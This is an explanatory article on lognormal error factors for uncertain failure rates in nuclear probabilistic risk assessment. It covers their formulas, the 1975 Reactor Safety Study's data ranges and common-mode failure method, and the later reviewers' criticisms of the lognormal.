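# Lognormal error factors for uncertain failure rates: nuclear practice and its use in AI risk models

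## What is an error factor?

An error factor measures how unsure an analyst is about a quantity, usually the failure rate of a piece of equipment. It is the 95th percentile of the analyst's distribution for that quantity, divided by the median. Suppose an analyst's median failure rate for a pump is one per 33,000 hours of running, with an error factor of 10. The analyst then thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the true rate is higher than one per 33,000 hours, and a 5 percent chance that it is higher than ten times that, or one per 3,300 hours.

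The term "error factor" is used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that lists the ways a plant can fail, gives each a probability or frequency, and combines them into an overall risk. Designers of nuclear power plants made little use of PRA until the 1970s. Its first major application was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975. According to the foreword to the NRC's 1983 *PRA Procedures Guide*, the study showed that analysts could use PRA to treat a whole nuclear plant systematically. Two inquiries into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island encouraged wider use, and by 1983 the industry had used PRA to assess the Indian Point, Limerick and Zion plants.

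The study needed a failure rate for every kind of pump, valve, relay and generator that mattered to safety, but many of these had few failure records. Its analysts therefore gave each rate a range instead of a single value, and described the range with a lognormal distribution. This is a skewed curve that is completely determined by its median and error factor. Nuclear analysts kept using the lognormal, which now also appears in models of AI risk.

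### Trees, rates and demands

A PRA of a reactor uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. It branches at each safety system that should respond, according to whether the system works or fails, so every path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree runs backward from the failure of one safety system to the component failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must happen together. If a plant has two emergency diesel generators, either of which could carry the load, and each fails to start 3 percent of the time, an AND gate gives a probability of 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 1,100, that both fail, provided that no shared cause disables both. Multiplying by the yearly frequency of grid failures gives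 the frequency of that accident. Adding the frequencies of all the accidents that ruin the reactor's fuel gives the core damage frequency, which is usually the main result reported. The NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE)* (2008) documents the agency's own program for these calculations, which could by then solve up to two million accident sequences.

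Every event at the bottom of a fault tree needs either a failure rate or a demand failure probability. A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a component per hour of operation or standby. A demand failure probability is the chance that a component fails when called on to act. A diesel generator needs both, because it has to start and then keep running. The NRC's *Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 per demand for failing to start and 0.0003 to 0.03 per hour for failing to run under emergency load.

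Converting a failure rate to a probability requires a time period. If a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it survives t hours is exp(−λt). When λt is small, the chance that it fails within t hours is close to λt.

For standby equipment, the failure rate and the time between tests together give the probability of failure on demand. A battery that fails in standby stays failed until the next test, so the chance that it won't work in an emergency is the fraction of time it spends in an undetected failed state. With a standby failure rate λ and a test every T hours, that fraction averages about λT/2. The study's range for a battery failing to give proper output was one to ten failures per million hours, and its tests were often a month, or 720 hours, apart. At the geometric middle of the range, about 3 per million hours, a battery has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of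 being dead when the plant needs it.

### Why nobody knows the rate

Engineers can estimate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the hours of service, but safety equipment often has no recorded failures. The study's range for a relay failing to energize was 3 to 30 failures per 100,000 demands. At the middle of that range, an engineer who tested one relay every month would wait more than 800 years, on average, to see it fail. For pipes more than three inches across, the range for a rupture or blockage was 3 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and its middle corresponds to about one failure in a million years. Pooling data from many plants helps, but it mixes different manufacturers, maintenance crews and operating conditions. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, notes that the problem is even harder in spaceflight,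 where components are highly reliable and manufacturers build few of them, so neither failures nor operating hours accumulate. Analysts instead use databases of similar parts or the judgment of engineers.

Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in events. Even someone who knew a diesel's failure rate exactly could not predict the hour it would break down. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity, in this case the failure rate itself. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

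The MIT lecture notes *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* (Apostolakis, 2007) illustrate the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty with a small example. An analyst believes that a component's failure rate is either 0.001 per hour, with probability 0.6, or 0.01 per hour, with probability 0.4. The component has a 90 percent chance of surviving 100 hours at the lower rate and a 37 percent chance at the higher rate. These survival chances are aleatory, while the probabilities the analyst assigns to the two rates are epistemic. The overall chance of survival is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.37, or about 69 percent. An error factor describes the same kind of epistemic uncertainty over a continuous range of possible rates.

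Failure rates differ from plant to plant, which statisticians call population variability. This variation is distinct from both chance in a single machine and ignorance about that machine. In the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC wanted results for a population of 100 reactors, so its analysts treated each rate mainly as something that varied across that population, while noting that a reader could also interpret the distribution as a statement of belief. One range therefore had to cover both real differences and ignorance, and a reader who finds an error factor in an old table cannot tell how much of it comes from each.

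### The lognormal and its formulas

A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm follows the ordinary bell-shaped normal curve. The logarithm can take any value, but the quantity itself can never fall below zero, and it has a long tail on the high side. Two parameters fix the curve: the median m, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, here written s. (Statisticians more often use μ for the mean of the logarithm, which is simply ln m, and σ for s.)

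The error factor (EF) follows from one fact about the normal curve, namely that 5 percent of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center. On the logarithmic scale the 95th percentile is therefore at ln m + 1.645s. Going back to the original scale turns the sum into a product, and the 95th percentile is m × exp(1.645s). Dividing by m gives the error factor, and taking logarithms gives s:

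EF = exp(1.645s), so s = ln(EF)/1.645

The normal curve is symmetric, so the 5th percentile lies just as far below the center on the logarithmic scale. Hence:

95th percentile = m × EF

5th percentile = m/EF

An analyst can calculate the median and the error factor from the 5th and 95th percentiles, the two ends of a ninety-percent interval. The median is the square root of their product, and the error factor is the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th.

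The mean takes one more step. It is the average of exp(x), where x follows a normal curve with center ln m and standard deviation s. Multiplying that curve by exp(x) produces another normal curve of the same width, with its center shifted up by s², times a constant. The constant is the mean:

mean = m × exp(s²/2)

So the mean always exceeds the median, and the gap grows with the square of s.

All of this assumes that the stated ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which may not be true when the range comes from a person's judgment. Britton and colleagues warn that experts who try to give these percentiles tend to give something closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. For a lognormal distribution, if an expert's stated error factor of 3 reached only the 75th percentile, the true error factor would be nearly 15.

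### A diesel generator

The study's range for a diesel failing to run is 0.0003 to 0.03 per hour. The ends are a factor of 100 apart, so the error factor is 10 and the median is 0.003 per hour, or one failure in about 330 hours of running. Then s = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40, and the mean is 0.003 × exp(1.40²/2) = 0.0080 per hour, or one failure in 125 hours.

A diesel that has to run for a full day has a 0.7 percent chance of failing if the true rate is at the bottom of this range, about 7 percent at the median and 51 percent at the top.

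The mode, where the density is highest, is a third way to define the center of the curve. For a lognormal it is m × exp(−s²), which for the diesel is about 0.0004 per hour, close to the bottom of the range. The mode, median and mean are all reasonable "typical" values, yet here they are 0.0004, 0.003 and 0.008. Engineers used to the normal curve, where all three are equal, have little reason to expect this difference.

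### Medians and means

How far apart the median and the mean lie depends only on the error factor.

| Error factor | s | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean falls | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5 percent of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63rd | 16% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 76th | 40% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 85th | 66% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |

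With an error factor of 3, the choice between mean and median hardly matters. At 30, the mean is about 8.5 times the median. At 100, it is 50 times the median and depends almost entirely on values that the analyst considers very unlikely. The mean passes the 95th percentile when s²/2 exceeds 1.645s. This happens at s = 3.29, an error factor of about 224. Beyond that point, the ninety-percent interval does not contain the distribution's mean.

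A reader therefore has to know whether a study reports the mean or the median. The mean is the right number for predicting how many failures will happen. The diesel's overall chance of failing in a given hour is an average over all the rates it might have, which comes to just under 0.8 percent, while the median rate suggests 0.3 percent. Means can also be added to get the mean of a total, which does not work for medians. Suppose that any one of ten components can disable a system, and that each has an independent failure rate with the diesel's median and error factor. The mean rate for the system is ten times 0.008, or 0.08 per hour. Adding the medians gives 0.03, which is lower than the true median of the total.

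The median's advantage is that it stays the same when the analyst becomes less certain. Britton and colleagues give the example of a part for which a contractor reports only a failure rate of 50 per million hours, and the analyst must assign an error factor of 9. If the 50 is the median, the mean is 122 and the 95th percentile is 450. If it is the mean, the median is about 20 and the 95th percentile is 184. If it is the mode, the mean is 727 and the 95th percentile is 2,680. In a hypothetical choice between a proven design and a redundant one whose parts had less certain failure rates, they found that which design looked safer depended on whether the analyst held the median, mean or mode fixed.

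With the mean fixed, a larger error factor pushes most of the curve toward lower rates, so admitting more uncertainty oddly makes the equipment look better on most measures. By the formulas above, even the 95th percentile starts to fall once the error factor passes 15. Britton and colleagues recommend fixing the median by default. That is sensible when the reported figure is a rough central guess, though the mean then rises with the error factor. An analyst with good evidence about the mean, such as a long count of failures, should still use that evidence.

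### Priors, posteriors and Monte Carlo simulation

Analysts can update the distribution for a failure rate with new data by using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The distribution before the update is called the prior, and the distribution afterward is called the posterior. In nuclear work, the prior usually rests on generic data, which are failure records pooled over many plants, and the new data are plant-specific, from the plant under study. The calculation multiplies the prior density at each possible rate by the probability of the observed data at that rate, then rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

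Apostolakis gives an example whose prior has the same median and error factor as the diesel: a median of 0.003 per hour, a 95th percentile of 0.03 and a mean of 0.008. Five components each run for 100 hours, and none fails. Simple counting would put the failure rate at zero, which nobody believes. In the Bayesian calculation the chance of seeing no failures in 500 component-hours is exp(−500λ), which is close to one for low rates and tiny for high ones. The results, per hour, are these:

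| | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| Posterior | 0.00015 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0037 |

The top of the range falls by a factor of eight and the bottom by a factor of only two, because a rate of 0.03 would have produced about 15 failures in that time, while a rate of 0.0003 would probably have produced none. The posterior is no longer lognormal, since its 95th percentile is about four times its median but its median is six times its 5th percentile. An error factor cannot describe this asymmetric range exactly, and the analyst has to find the percentiles numerically. Gamma and beta distributions later made that step unnecessary.

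An analyst can also use the update to check the prior. Britton and colleagues argue that anyone who believes the prior should believe the posterior, so an analyst who finds the posterior implausible probably started from a bad prior.

Once every basic event has a distribution, the analyst has to find the resulting distribution of the core damage frequency. A large fault tree has no simple formula for this, so the analyst uses Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the core damage frequency from those values, and repeats the process thousands of times. The results give the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the mean. The NRC's software also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into intervals of equal probability and draws once from each, so that a modest number of runs still covers the tails.

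Simple random sampling estimates the mean less precisely when the error factor is large. With 10,000 draws of a single input, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 2.5 percent for an error factor of 10 and about 50 percent for an error factor of 100. At an error factor of 100, most of the mean comes from a few very large values that may or may not appear in a given run.

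## How did the Reactor Safety Study turn scattered data into ranges?

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power, launched the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was. Earlier attempts had gone badly. According to Bartel (2016) in *WASH-1400*, General Electric gave up on a similar project in the 1950s partly because its failure data did not suit the statistical method. The AEC obtained two estimates in the mid-1960s, which Wellock (2021) describes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. One used a small amount of operating data and put the chance of a major accident as high as one in 500 per year of reactor operation. The other combined failure data with judgment and put the chance between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion per year. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

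Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. Wellock quotes Rasmussen's warning at the outset: "There will be a significant lack of precision in our final result." The work took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars, according to the executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). By the time the team finished, Congress had transferred regulation to the new NRC. The team had to estimate the risk to the public from the 100 large water-cooled reactors that the AEC expected to be running by about 1980. Some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had produced no melted fuel, so the team could not measure that risk directly and had to build the estimate from the failure rates of individual parts.

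### Military, industrial and British records

A conventional reliability calculation uses one best value for each part. To get that value, engineers look for records that match the part's "pedigree": its type, manufacturer, way of failing, specifications and surroundings. Few reactor parts had such records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), Appendix III of the study, used ranges instead of single values, so it could draw on records from equipment that was only roughly similar.

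The Reactor Safety Study collected values from the Navy, the Air Force, NASA, handbooks and general industry. Chemical plants supplied some of the figures for instruments. Data from test reactors that ran at extremely high temperatures helped set the rates for pumps that must keep working inside the reactor building after an accident. The study also used a British survey by Phillips and Warwick, which covered 132 failures, mostly of pressure vessels, in about 100,000 plant-years. The UK's Systems Reliability Service reported three pipe defects a year for every ten million feet of piping, based on about 70 conventional boiler plants. No comparable records existed for human error, so the analysts relied heavily on judgment. They assumed, for example, that an operator would still have a one in ten chance of acting wrongly 30 minutes into an extreme emergency.

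Some of the estimates were very indirect, such as those for breaks in large coolant pipes. No commercial reactor had had such a break in about 150 reactor-years. The analysts took one break in 150 reactor-years as an upper limit and assumed that a tenth of a plant's large piping could cause a loss of coolant if it broke, which gave at most 7 breaks per 10,000 plant-years. A second estimate started from four partial pipe breaks at 17 reactors in 1972. The analysts assumed that about 5 percent of the piping could cause a loss of coolant and that about 5 percent of pipe failures end in complete severance, which gave 5 breaks per 10,000 plant-years. A third estimate used a General Electric study of conventional power stations, which had found 19 complete severances in 9,000 plant-years. Counting only the share of piping that could cause a loss of coolant, this gave about 1 per 10,000 plant-years.

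These three figures agree to within a factor of ten, but they are not independent, because the 5 percent share for severance came partly from the same General Electric study. The analysts gave pipe breaks an error factor of 10, wide enough to cover all the sources.

### Counting failures at 17 plants

Where reactors had their own failure records, the analysts based a range mainly on them. These records were poor because plants had written them with little thought that anyone would later calculate rates from them, and older reports contained less. The analysts therefore calculated their averages from 1972 alone and checked that the 1973 reports looked similar.

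Utilities had reported about 700 failures and anomalies for 1972. The analysts kept only the plants that had operated for the whole year, eight with pressurized-water reactors and nine with boiling-water reactors, and only the failures relevant to safety. That left 303 failures. Valves accounted for about a third of them, instruments for 16 percent, pumps for 8 percent and diesel generators for 7 percent. Many had mundane causes. One diesel failed to start because of oil on its distributor points, and another because rust particles had blocked a small opening in an air relay. Failures per plant ranged from 3 to 44.

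Two formulas turned these counts into averages:

failure rate = failures ÷ (plants × components per plant × hours)

demand failure probability = failures ÷ (plants × components per plant × tests per component)

The 17 plants had 51 diesel generators, and the analysts assumed that each one was tested 12 times a year. The generators failed 21 times, so the average failure rate was 21 ÷ (51 × 12), or 0.034 per demand. For instruments, the analysts counted 50 failures among about 5,600 devices over 8,760 hours, or one failure per million hours. They estimated the number of components from what an average plant contained.

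The analysts also calculated ordinary 90 percent confidence bounds for these averages but set them aside. The upper bound was generally 3 to 10 times the lower. These bounds describe how precisely a count of failures determines an average, but they leave out the error from lumping together different designs and kinds of failure. For the diesels, the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.023 to 0.049 from 21 failures, so the upper bound is about twice the lower. The analysts adopted a range of 0.01 to 0.1, in which the upper bound is 10 times the lower.

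### Laying a range over the points

For each type of component, the analysts plotted the values from all their sources and decided how much weight each one deserved. They then chose a range that covered about 90 percent of the points, took its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and fitted a lognormal distribution. The weighting depended on the experience of people who had worked in reliability or in nuclear plants, and the team went through several rounds before settling on final values.

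They also rounded each end of the range to the nearest half power of ten, so the permitted values were 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and so on, where 0.03 stands for 10 to the power of −1.5, or about 0.032. An endpoint of 0.02 became 0.03, and one of 0.015 became 0.01. Rounding could move an endpoint up or down by a factor of up to 1.8. The analysts considered this harmless because their sources agreed only to within one or two orders of magnitude, and most of the final ranges were that wide too.

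The rounding also determined the error factors, which depend only on the ratio between the two ends of a range. A range one order of magnitude wide has an error factor of 3.2, which the analysts listed as 3. Two orders give 10, and three give 30. The study's tables of mechanical and electrical parts contain no other values. An error factor of 3 for a valve and 10 for an instrument therefore indicates that the analysts knew the valve's rate better, but reveals little about how much better, because the factors before rounding might have been 5 and 7.

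In Appendix III, the analysts defended their loose definition of a 90 percent range, finding that it made little difference if a range really covered 85 or 95 percent of the possibilities. The lognormal formulas support this for narrow ranges. With an error factor of 10, the mean is 2.7 times the median if the range covers 90 percent, 3.6 times if it covers 85 percent and 2.0 times if it covers 95 percent. The definition starts to matter for the study's widest ranges, with an error factor of 30, where the mean could be anywhere from 4.5 to 16 times the median.

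### How the ranges compared with their sources

The table sets some of the assessed ranges beside the averages that follow from the 1972 counts.

| Component and failure | Assessed range | Error factor | Average at reactors, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start, per demand | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 | 0.034 |
| Pump fails to start, per demand | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 3 | 0.0024 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to operate, per demand | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 3 | 0.0022 (all valves) |
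| Control rod fails to insert, per demand | 0.00003 to 0.0003 | 3 | 0.0003 |
| Instrument fails to operate, per hour | 0.0000001 to 0.00001 | 10 | 0.000001 |

All five averages fall inside their ranges or at the edge. The diesels and instruments are almost exactly in the middle, while the pumps, valves and control rods are near the top. The pump average is too high for this comparison, because many of the 24 pump failures were leaks or worn parts rather than failures to start. At the pressurized-water plants alone, control rods failed to insert nearly once in 1,000 tests, about three times the top of the range, though this rate is based on only four failures.

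This agreement is weak evidence that the ranges were right, because the analysts checked the ranges against the same reactor averages they had used to set them. Only records from later years could provide an independent test.

The industrial figures had less influence. Industrial sources gave between 0.0001 and 0.001 failures per hour for a diesel that has started and must keep running. The analysts chose 0.0003 to 0.03, so the highest industrial figure was a third of their median. They evidently expected a diesel carrying a plant's emergency load to do worse than diesels elsewhere. For instruments, the highest industrial figure came from the chemical industry and was six times the top of the assessed range. For air-operated valves, the highest industrial figure was 20 times the top of the range, but it also included failures caused by a bad air supply.

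A few people decided which data sources resembled a nuclear plant, so a range did not summarize all the data. A source they considered unlike a plant could fall well outside the range.

### What the spread stood for

The analysts interpreted each distribution mainly as variation across the 100 plants, though they also allowed it to be interpreted as a Bayesian prior. Under the first interpretation, the diesel range means that diesels fail to start on more than one in ten attempts at about five plants, and on fewer than one in a hundred at about five others.

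Many of the points on the analysts' plots, however, were averages for a whole industry or branch of the military, so the points were not a sample of 100 plants. Averaging hides the differences between plants, so a spread of averages tends to be too narrow. But a warship and a chemical works differ in ways that two reactors do not, which makes the spread too wide. Nobody could say which effect was larger. The analysts reported only that the plant-to-plant variation they could observe in reactor records was "not inconsistent" with the widths they had chosen.

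The interpretation of a lognormal can change the results. The analysts needed to know how often plants repaired their pumps, because a pump under repair is unavailable in an emergency. Maintenance reports suggested that the time between repairs ranged from 1 to 12 months. A lognormal fitted to that range has a mean of 4.6 months, and the analysts took its reciprocal, 0.22 repairs a month, as the mean frequency. This is correct if the intervals between repairs follow that distribution for every pump. If instead some plants repair their pumps monthly and others yearly, the same lognormal gives an average frequency over all plants of 0.38 a month, which is 1.8 times as high.

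The fraction of time a pump is out for repair equals the frequency times the average length of a repair, 7 hours, divided by the 720 hours in a month. This comes to about 0.2 percent, and maintenance records from four reactors gave 0.25 percent. For diesels the model gave 0.6 percent and the records 1 percent. The analysts called this adequate agreement.

The Reactor Safety Study argued that a risk assessment needs results that are correct only to about an order of magnitude, so it can use data that a reliability engineer would reject. The study also warned that its figures might not be accurate enough for ordinary reliability work. The argument for looser accuracy is reasonable if the purpose is to decide whether reactor accidents are much rarer than dam failures or air crashes. But order-of-magnitude errors in the inputs don't necessarily produce an order-of-magnitude error in the result,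 because the way errors combine depends on how the components are connected.

### The SAMPLE program

The analysts wrote the failure probability of each safety system as a function of the failure rates and demand failure probabilities of its parts. A computer program called SAMPLE then used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the ranges through each function and produce a median and a 90% interval for each system.

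The width of that interval depends on whether one failure is enough to disable the system or several are needed. Suppose a system fails only if two parts both fail, and each part has an error factor of 10. If the two draws are independent, the standard deviations of the logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving the system an error factor of 10^√2, or about 26. If instead any one of ten such parts can disable the system, its failure probability is roughly a sum, in which high and low values partly cancel, and its error factor is only about 3.

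Order-of-magnitude inputs can therefore give a result with order-of-magnitude accuracy when many parts contribute to a sum, but not when several rare failures have to coincide. Reactor safety depends on such coincidences being rare, because designers install backups for the most important equipment.

### When backups fail together

Backups are useful only if they do not fail together for the same reason, which engineers in the 1970s called a common-mode failure. The analysts found that 33 of the 303 failures from 1972, or about 11 percent, were common-mode failures or could easily have become one. The share was nearly the same for both types of reactor. In one case, all four sensors that detect a low water level in the reactor were out of adjustment, and the same person had calibrated them all. In another, six isolation valves did not respond to a safety signal because a technician had forgotten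 to remove temporary wiring.

For most combinations of parts, there were too few such events to estimate a probability directly. The study's Appendix IV, on bounding techniques for common-mode failures, dealt with this by working from two limits. Suppose that two parts fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is p₁ × p₂. A shared cause can raise that chance, but it can't raise it above the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because both parts cannot fail more often than the more reliable one does. The analysts took the geometric mean of the two limits, which became known as the "square root" method:

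chance that both fail = √(lower limit × upper limit)

If two diesels each fail to start 3 percent of the time, the probability that both fail has a lower limit of 0.0009, which assumes independent failures, and an upper limit of 0.03. The geometric mean of these limits is 0.005, about six times the lower limit. The Reactor Safety Study used the same method for a single component, taking the geometric mean of the two ends of its range as the median.

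The analysts also judged this pair directly. If the plant loses power from the grid just as a pipe breaks, both diesels have to take on the whole emergency load suddenly, which could trip them both. The analysts put the chance of this at 0.01, based on engineering analyses and a small amount of data. The grid would fail at that moment about once in 1,000 times, so the chance of losing all power was about 1 in 100,000. Treating the diesels as independent would have given a figure ten times lower, while the square root method would have come within a factor of two of their judgment.

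The rule's success with diesels does not show that it works in general. For two identical parts, it implies that if one has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is √p. That is 17 percent for diesels but only 1 percent for parts that fail once in 10,000 demands, so using the rule means assuming that more reliable equipment is also less exposed to shared causes. But one technician's miscalibration can disable four excellent sensors as easily as four poor ones. The survey of 1972 failures could not confirm the assumption because it did not sort events by the reliability of the part.

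If the two limits are the ends of a 90% interval, the error factor also follows from arithmetic. For two identical parts, it is 1/√p, where p is each part's failure probability. That gives 6 for the diesels and 32 for parts that fail once in 1,000 demands. With three parts that each fail once in 100 demands, the limits are one in a million and one in 100, and the error factor is 100. The error factor for a single pump came from plotted data and judgment about those data, but the error factor for a group of backups could come from just their number and individual failure rates, without any evidence about how often they fail together.

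## What justified the lognormal shape, and what did reviewers object to?

Infinitely many curves share the same 5th and 95th percentiles, so an analyst who has a range for a failure rate still has to choose a shape. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the Reactor Safety Study's analysts had fitted nearly every piece of data to a lognormal, and had also chosen it whenever they had to pick an unknown distribution by judgment. The report came from a seven-member panel that the NRC set up in 1977 to review the study, usually called the Lewis Committee after its chair, the physicist Harold Lewis.

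Some arguments for the lognormal are about convenience, since the curve is easy to specify and calculate with. Others give reasons to expect real failure rates to follow the curve. Convenience can justify the lognormal as an approximation, but it gives no reason to trust the curve's tails.

### Arguments from convenience

In Appendix III, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that a lognormal has two parameters, so the two ends of a range determine it. An engineer can usually defend a low and a high value for a pump's failure rate but has no basis for the third number that a more flexible curve would need. This is a good reason to prefer a two-parameter curve, but the gamma and Weibull distributions also have two parameters, as does the log-uniform, which spreads probability evenly over the powers of ten between two limits.

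The lognormal also fills in the missing information by assumption. For the running diesel, the choice of curve sets the median at 0.003 failures per hour and puts a 1 percent chance on a rate above one failure in 13 hours.

The scatter of the data is another argument for the lognormal. The study's sources disagreed by one or two powers of ten, and engineers often express such uncertainty as "a factor of ten either way," which translates directly into a median and an error factor. The lognormal also simplifies the arithmetic when an analyst multiplies probabilities along an accident sequence, because the product of independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal. If a failure rate is lognormal, the average time between failures is lognormal too, with the same error factor.

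But data that scatter over powers of ten justify only a logarithmic scale. On that scale the values could be spread evenly, bunched at one end or split into two clusters. The lognormal's convenient arithmetic was also little help to the analysts, because they relied on Monte Carlo simulation, which can draw from any distribution.

The study's argument that the exact definition of a 90 percent range hardly matters concerns only the width of a lognormal. It can't show that the shape is unimportant, because the study never replaces the lognormal with a different curve. Martz, Beckman and colleagues did try different shapes in *A Comparison of Methods for Uncertainty Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, and found that several skewed curves gave similar results while symmetric ones did not.

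### Positive and skewed

A failure rate can't be negative, but a normal curve assigns some probability to negative values. For the running diesel, a normal curve with the same median, 0.003 per hour, and the same 95th percentile, 0.03, would put 43 percent of its probability below zero.

Another reason for the lognormal shape is that failure rates are likely to have a long tail on the high side. If a typical diesel fails at a rate of 0.003 per hour, a perfect one is better by only 0.003, but one with a manufacturing defect or a careless maintenance crew can be worse by 0.03 or more. Because real machines vary this way, a symmetric curve cannot describe any rate that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

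Gamma and Weibull curves can also be positive and skewed, so those properties don't single out the lognormal. The curves differ near zero, where the lognormal's density falls to nothing while that of a very spread-out gamma keeps rising. An analyst who chooses the lognormal therefore assumes that almost no plant has equipment far better than the bottom of the range. The study had little evidence about this, because a part that never fails leaves no failures to count.

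The lognormal has no upper limit, which is a problem for demand failure probabilities because they can't exceed 1. With a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 10, 5 percent of the distribution lies above 1. Most of the study's hardware was too reliable for this to matter. For a diesel failing to start, with a range of 0.01 to 0.1, less than one millionth of the distribution lies above 1.

### Products of many factors

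The best argument that failure rates really are lognormal assumes that their causes multiply. Suppose that a pump's failure rate is a typical rate multiplied by separate factors for its manufacturer, the temperature of the room, the quality of its maintenance, and so on. The logarithm of the rate is then a sum of logarithms. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities approximately follows a normal curve if none of them dominates, so the rate itself is approximately lognormal.

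Engineers sometimes calculated failure rates this way. The study's Appendix IV mentions "k factors," which adjust a part's failure rate for its operating conditions.

Multiplying just a few independent factors can produce error factors as large as the study's. If four independent factors each double or halve a rate with equal probability, the standard deviation of the rate's logarithm is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. A lognormal with this standard deviation has an error factor of just under 10. But the rate can never be more than 16 times its median, whereas the lognormal gives a 2.3 percent chance of exceeding that limit. The approximation improves as the number of factors grows, and it is least accurate in the tails.

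One large factor can also make the lognormal a poor approximation. Lewis and colleagues noted that many reactors in 1975 lacked an automatic trip for their recirculation pumps. In the boiling-water reactor the study examined, this trip cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt (the melting of the reactor's fuel) by a factor of ten. If plants were otherwise similar, their probabilities would form two clusters a factor of ten apart, and a lognormal fitted to all the plants would peak between them.

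Many causes of failure add rather than multiply. A diesel can fail to start because of dirty oil, a blocked relay or a technician's mistake, and its total failure rate is the sum of the rates for each cause. The study's failure rates were also sums, covering hardware, testing, maintenance, human error and the environment. A sum of many small independent contributions tends toward a normal curve. If one or two causes dominate, the sum can stay skewed and look roughly lognormal, but the central limit theorem doesn't explain that shape.

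The argument is also about differences between pumps, but an analyst may be uncertain about a single pump whose rate is fixed. In that case, the analyst's errors may multiply. For example, the study estimated the frequency of large pipe breaks partly by multiplying the rate of partial breaks by two uncertain fractions. If each number could be wrong by some factor in either direction, the uncertainty in the product would be roughly lognormal. But the analysts drew most of the study's ranges around a few published values instead of calculating them this way, so the theorem gives those ranges little support.

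### Comparing the curves with data

According to Lewis and colleagues, the study chose the lognormal shape based on engineering judgment, particularly the claim that failure probabilities in other familiar systems roughly follow lognormal distributions. The obvious test is to compare the curves with failure records.

Appendix III has four plots, for pumps, valves, electric clutches and diesels, that compare the study's lognormal with the raw values from its sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that the curves would not necessarily be the ones that fit the points best. The analysts had set them by assessment and had given more weight to records from nuclear plants than to less relevant data. The plots are therefore a poor test of the lognormal shape, because points could miss a curve either because the shape is wrong or because the analysts distrusted those points.

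For the running diesel, even the highest industrial figure is only at the 22nd percentile of the curve the analysts adopted.

Lewis and colleagues found that some of the study's data did not look lognormal. Other data looked lognormal but the fit was bad, for example with every point on one side of the curve. Sometimes there were too few points to tell. They suggested that some of the bad fits came from time pressure or a draftsman's sloppiness. They didn't think these problems mattered much, because none of the fits they had seen was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or, at most, three. They accepted the lognormal as an adequate summary of most of the data.

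The failures that utilities reported in 1972 allow a rough check of this conclusion. An average over many plants estimates the mean of a distribution, and each of the study's ranges implies a mean if the distribution is lognormal. The observed averages were all within a factor of three of the implied means. They were about 0.8 times the implied mean for diesels failing to start, 2 times for pumps and valves, 2.5 times for control rods and 0.4 times for instruments.

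This is weak support because the ranges were partly based on the same averages. It also provides little evidence about the upper tail of each curve, where the study had almost no data.

### The regulatory staff's comments in 1974

The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974), which had sponsored the study, reviewed a draft in November 1974. They called it a significant breakthrough but thought it overestimated the frequency of core melts. They noted that many people found the lognormal distribution "intuitively satisfying," and asked the team to discuss its use more fully and to base it on reliability data as far as practicable.

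They objected more specifically that the study reported the median probability of each accident sequence, which the staff estimated made the results too optimistic by about a factor of two. The mean of a lognormal is twice its median when the error factor is about 7, so their estimate fits moderately uncertain sequences and is too low for the most uncertain ones.

Lewis and colleagues later treated the use of the median as a labeling issue, since anyone who knows the median and spread of a lognormal can calculate its mean. But this doesn't help readers who see only the headline figures. The study compared reactor accidents with other dangers, such as air travel, for which accident records give averages. Comparing a median for reactors with an average for airplanes makes reactors look safer than they should.

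The staff also questioned a procedure called "smoothing." The analysts had sorted accidents into categories by how much radioactive material would escape. Because they were unsure how large each release would be, they added 10 percent of each category's probability to each category next to it. Suppose one category has a probability of one in 10 million per year and its neighbor one in 100,000. Smoothing adds one in a million to the first, which makes it 11 times as likely.

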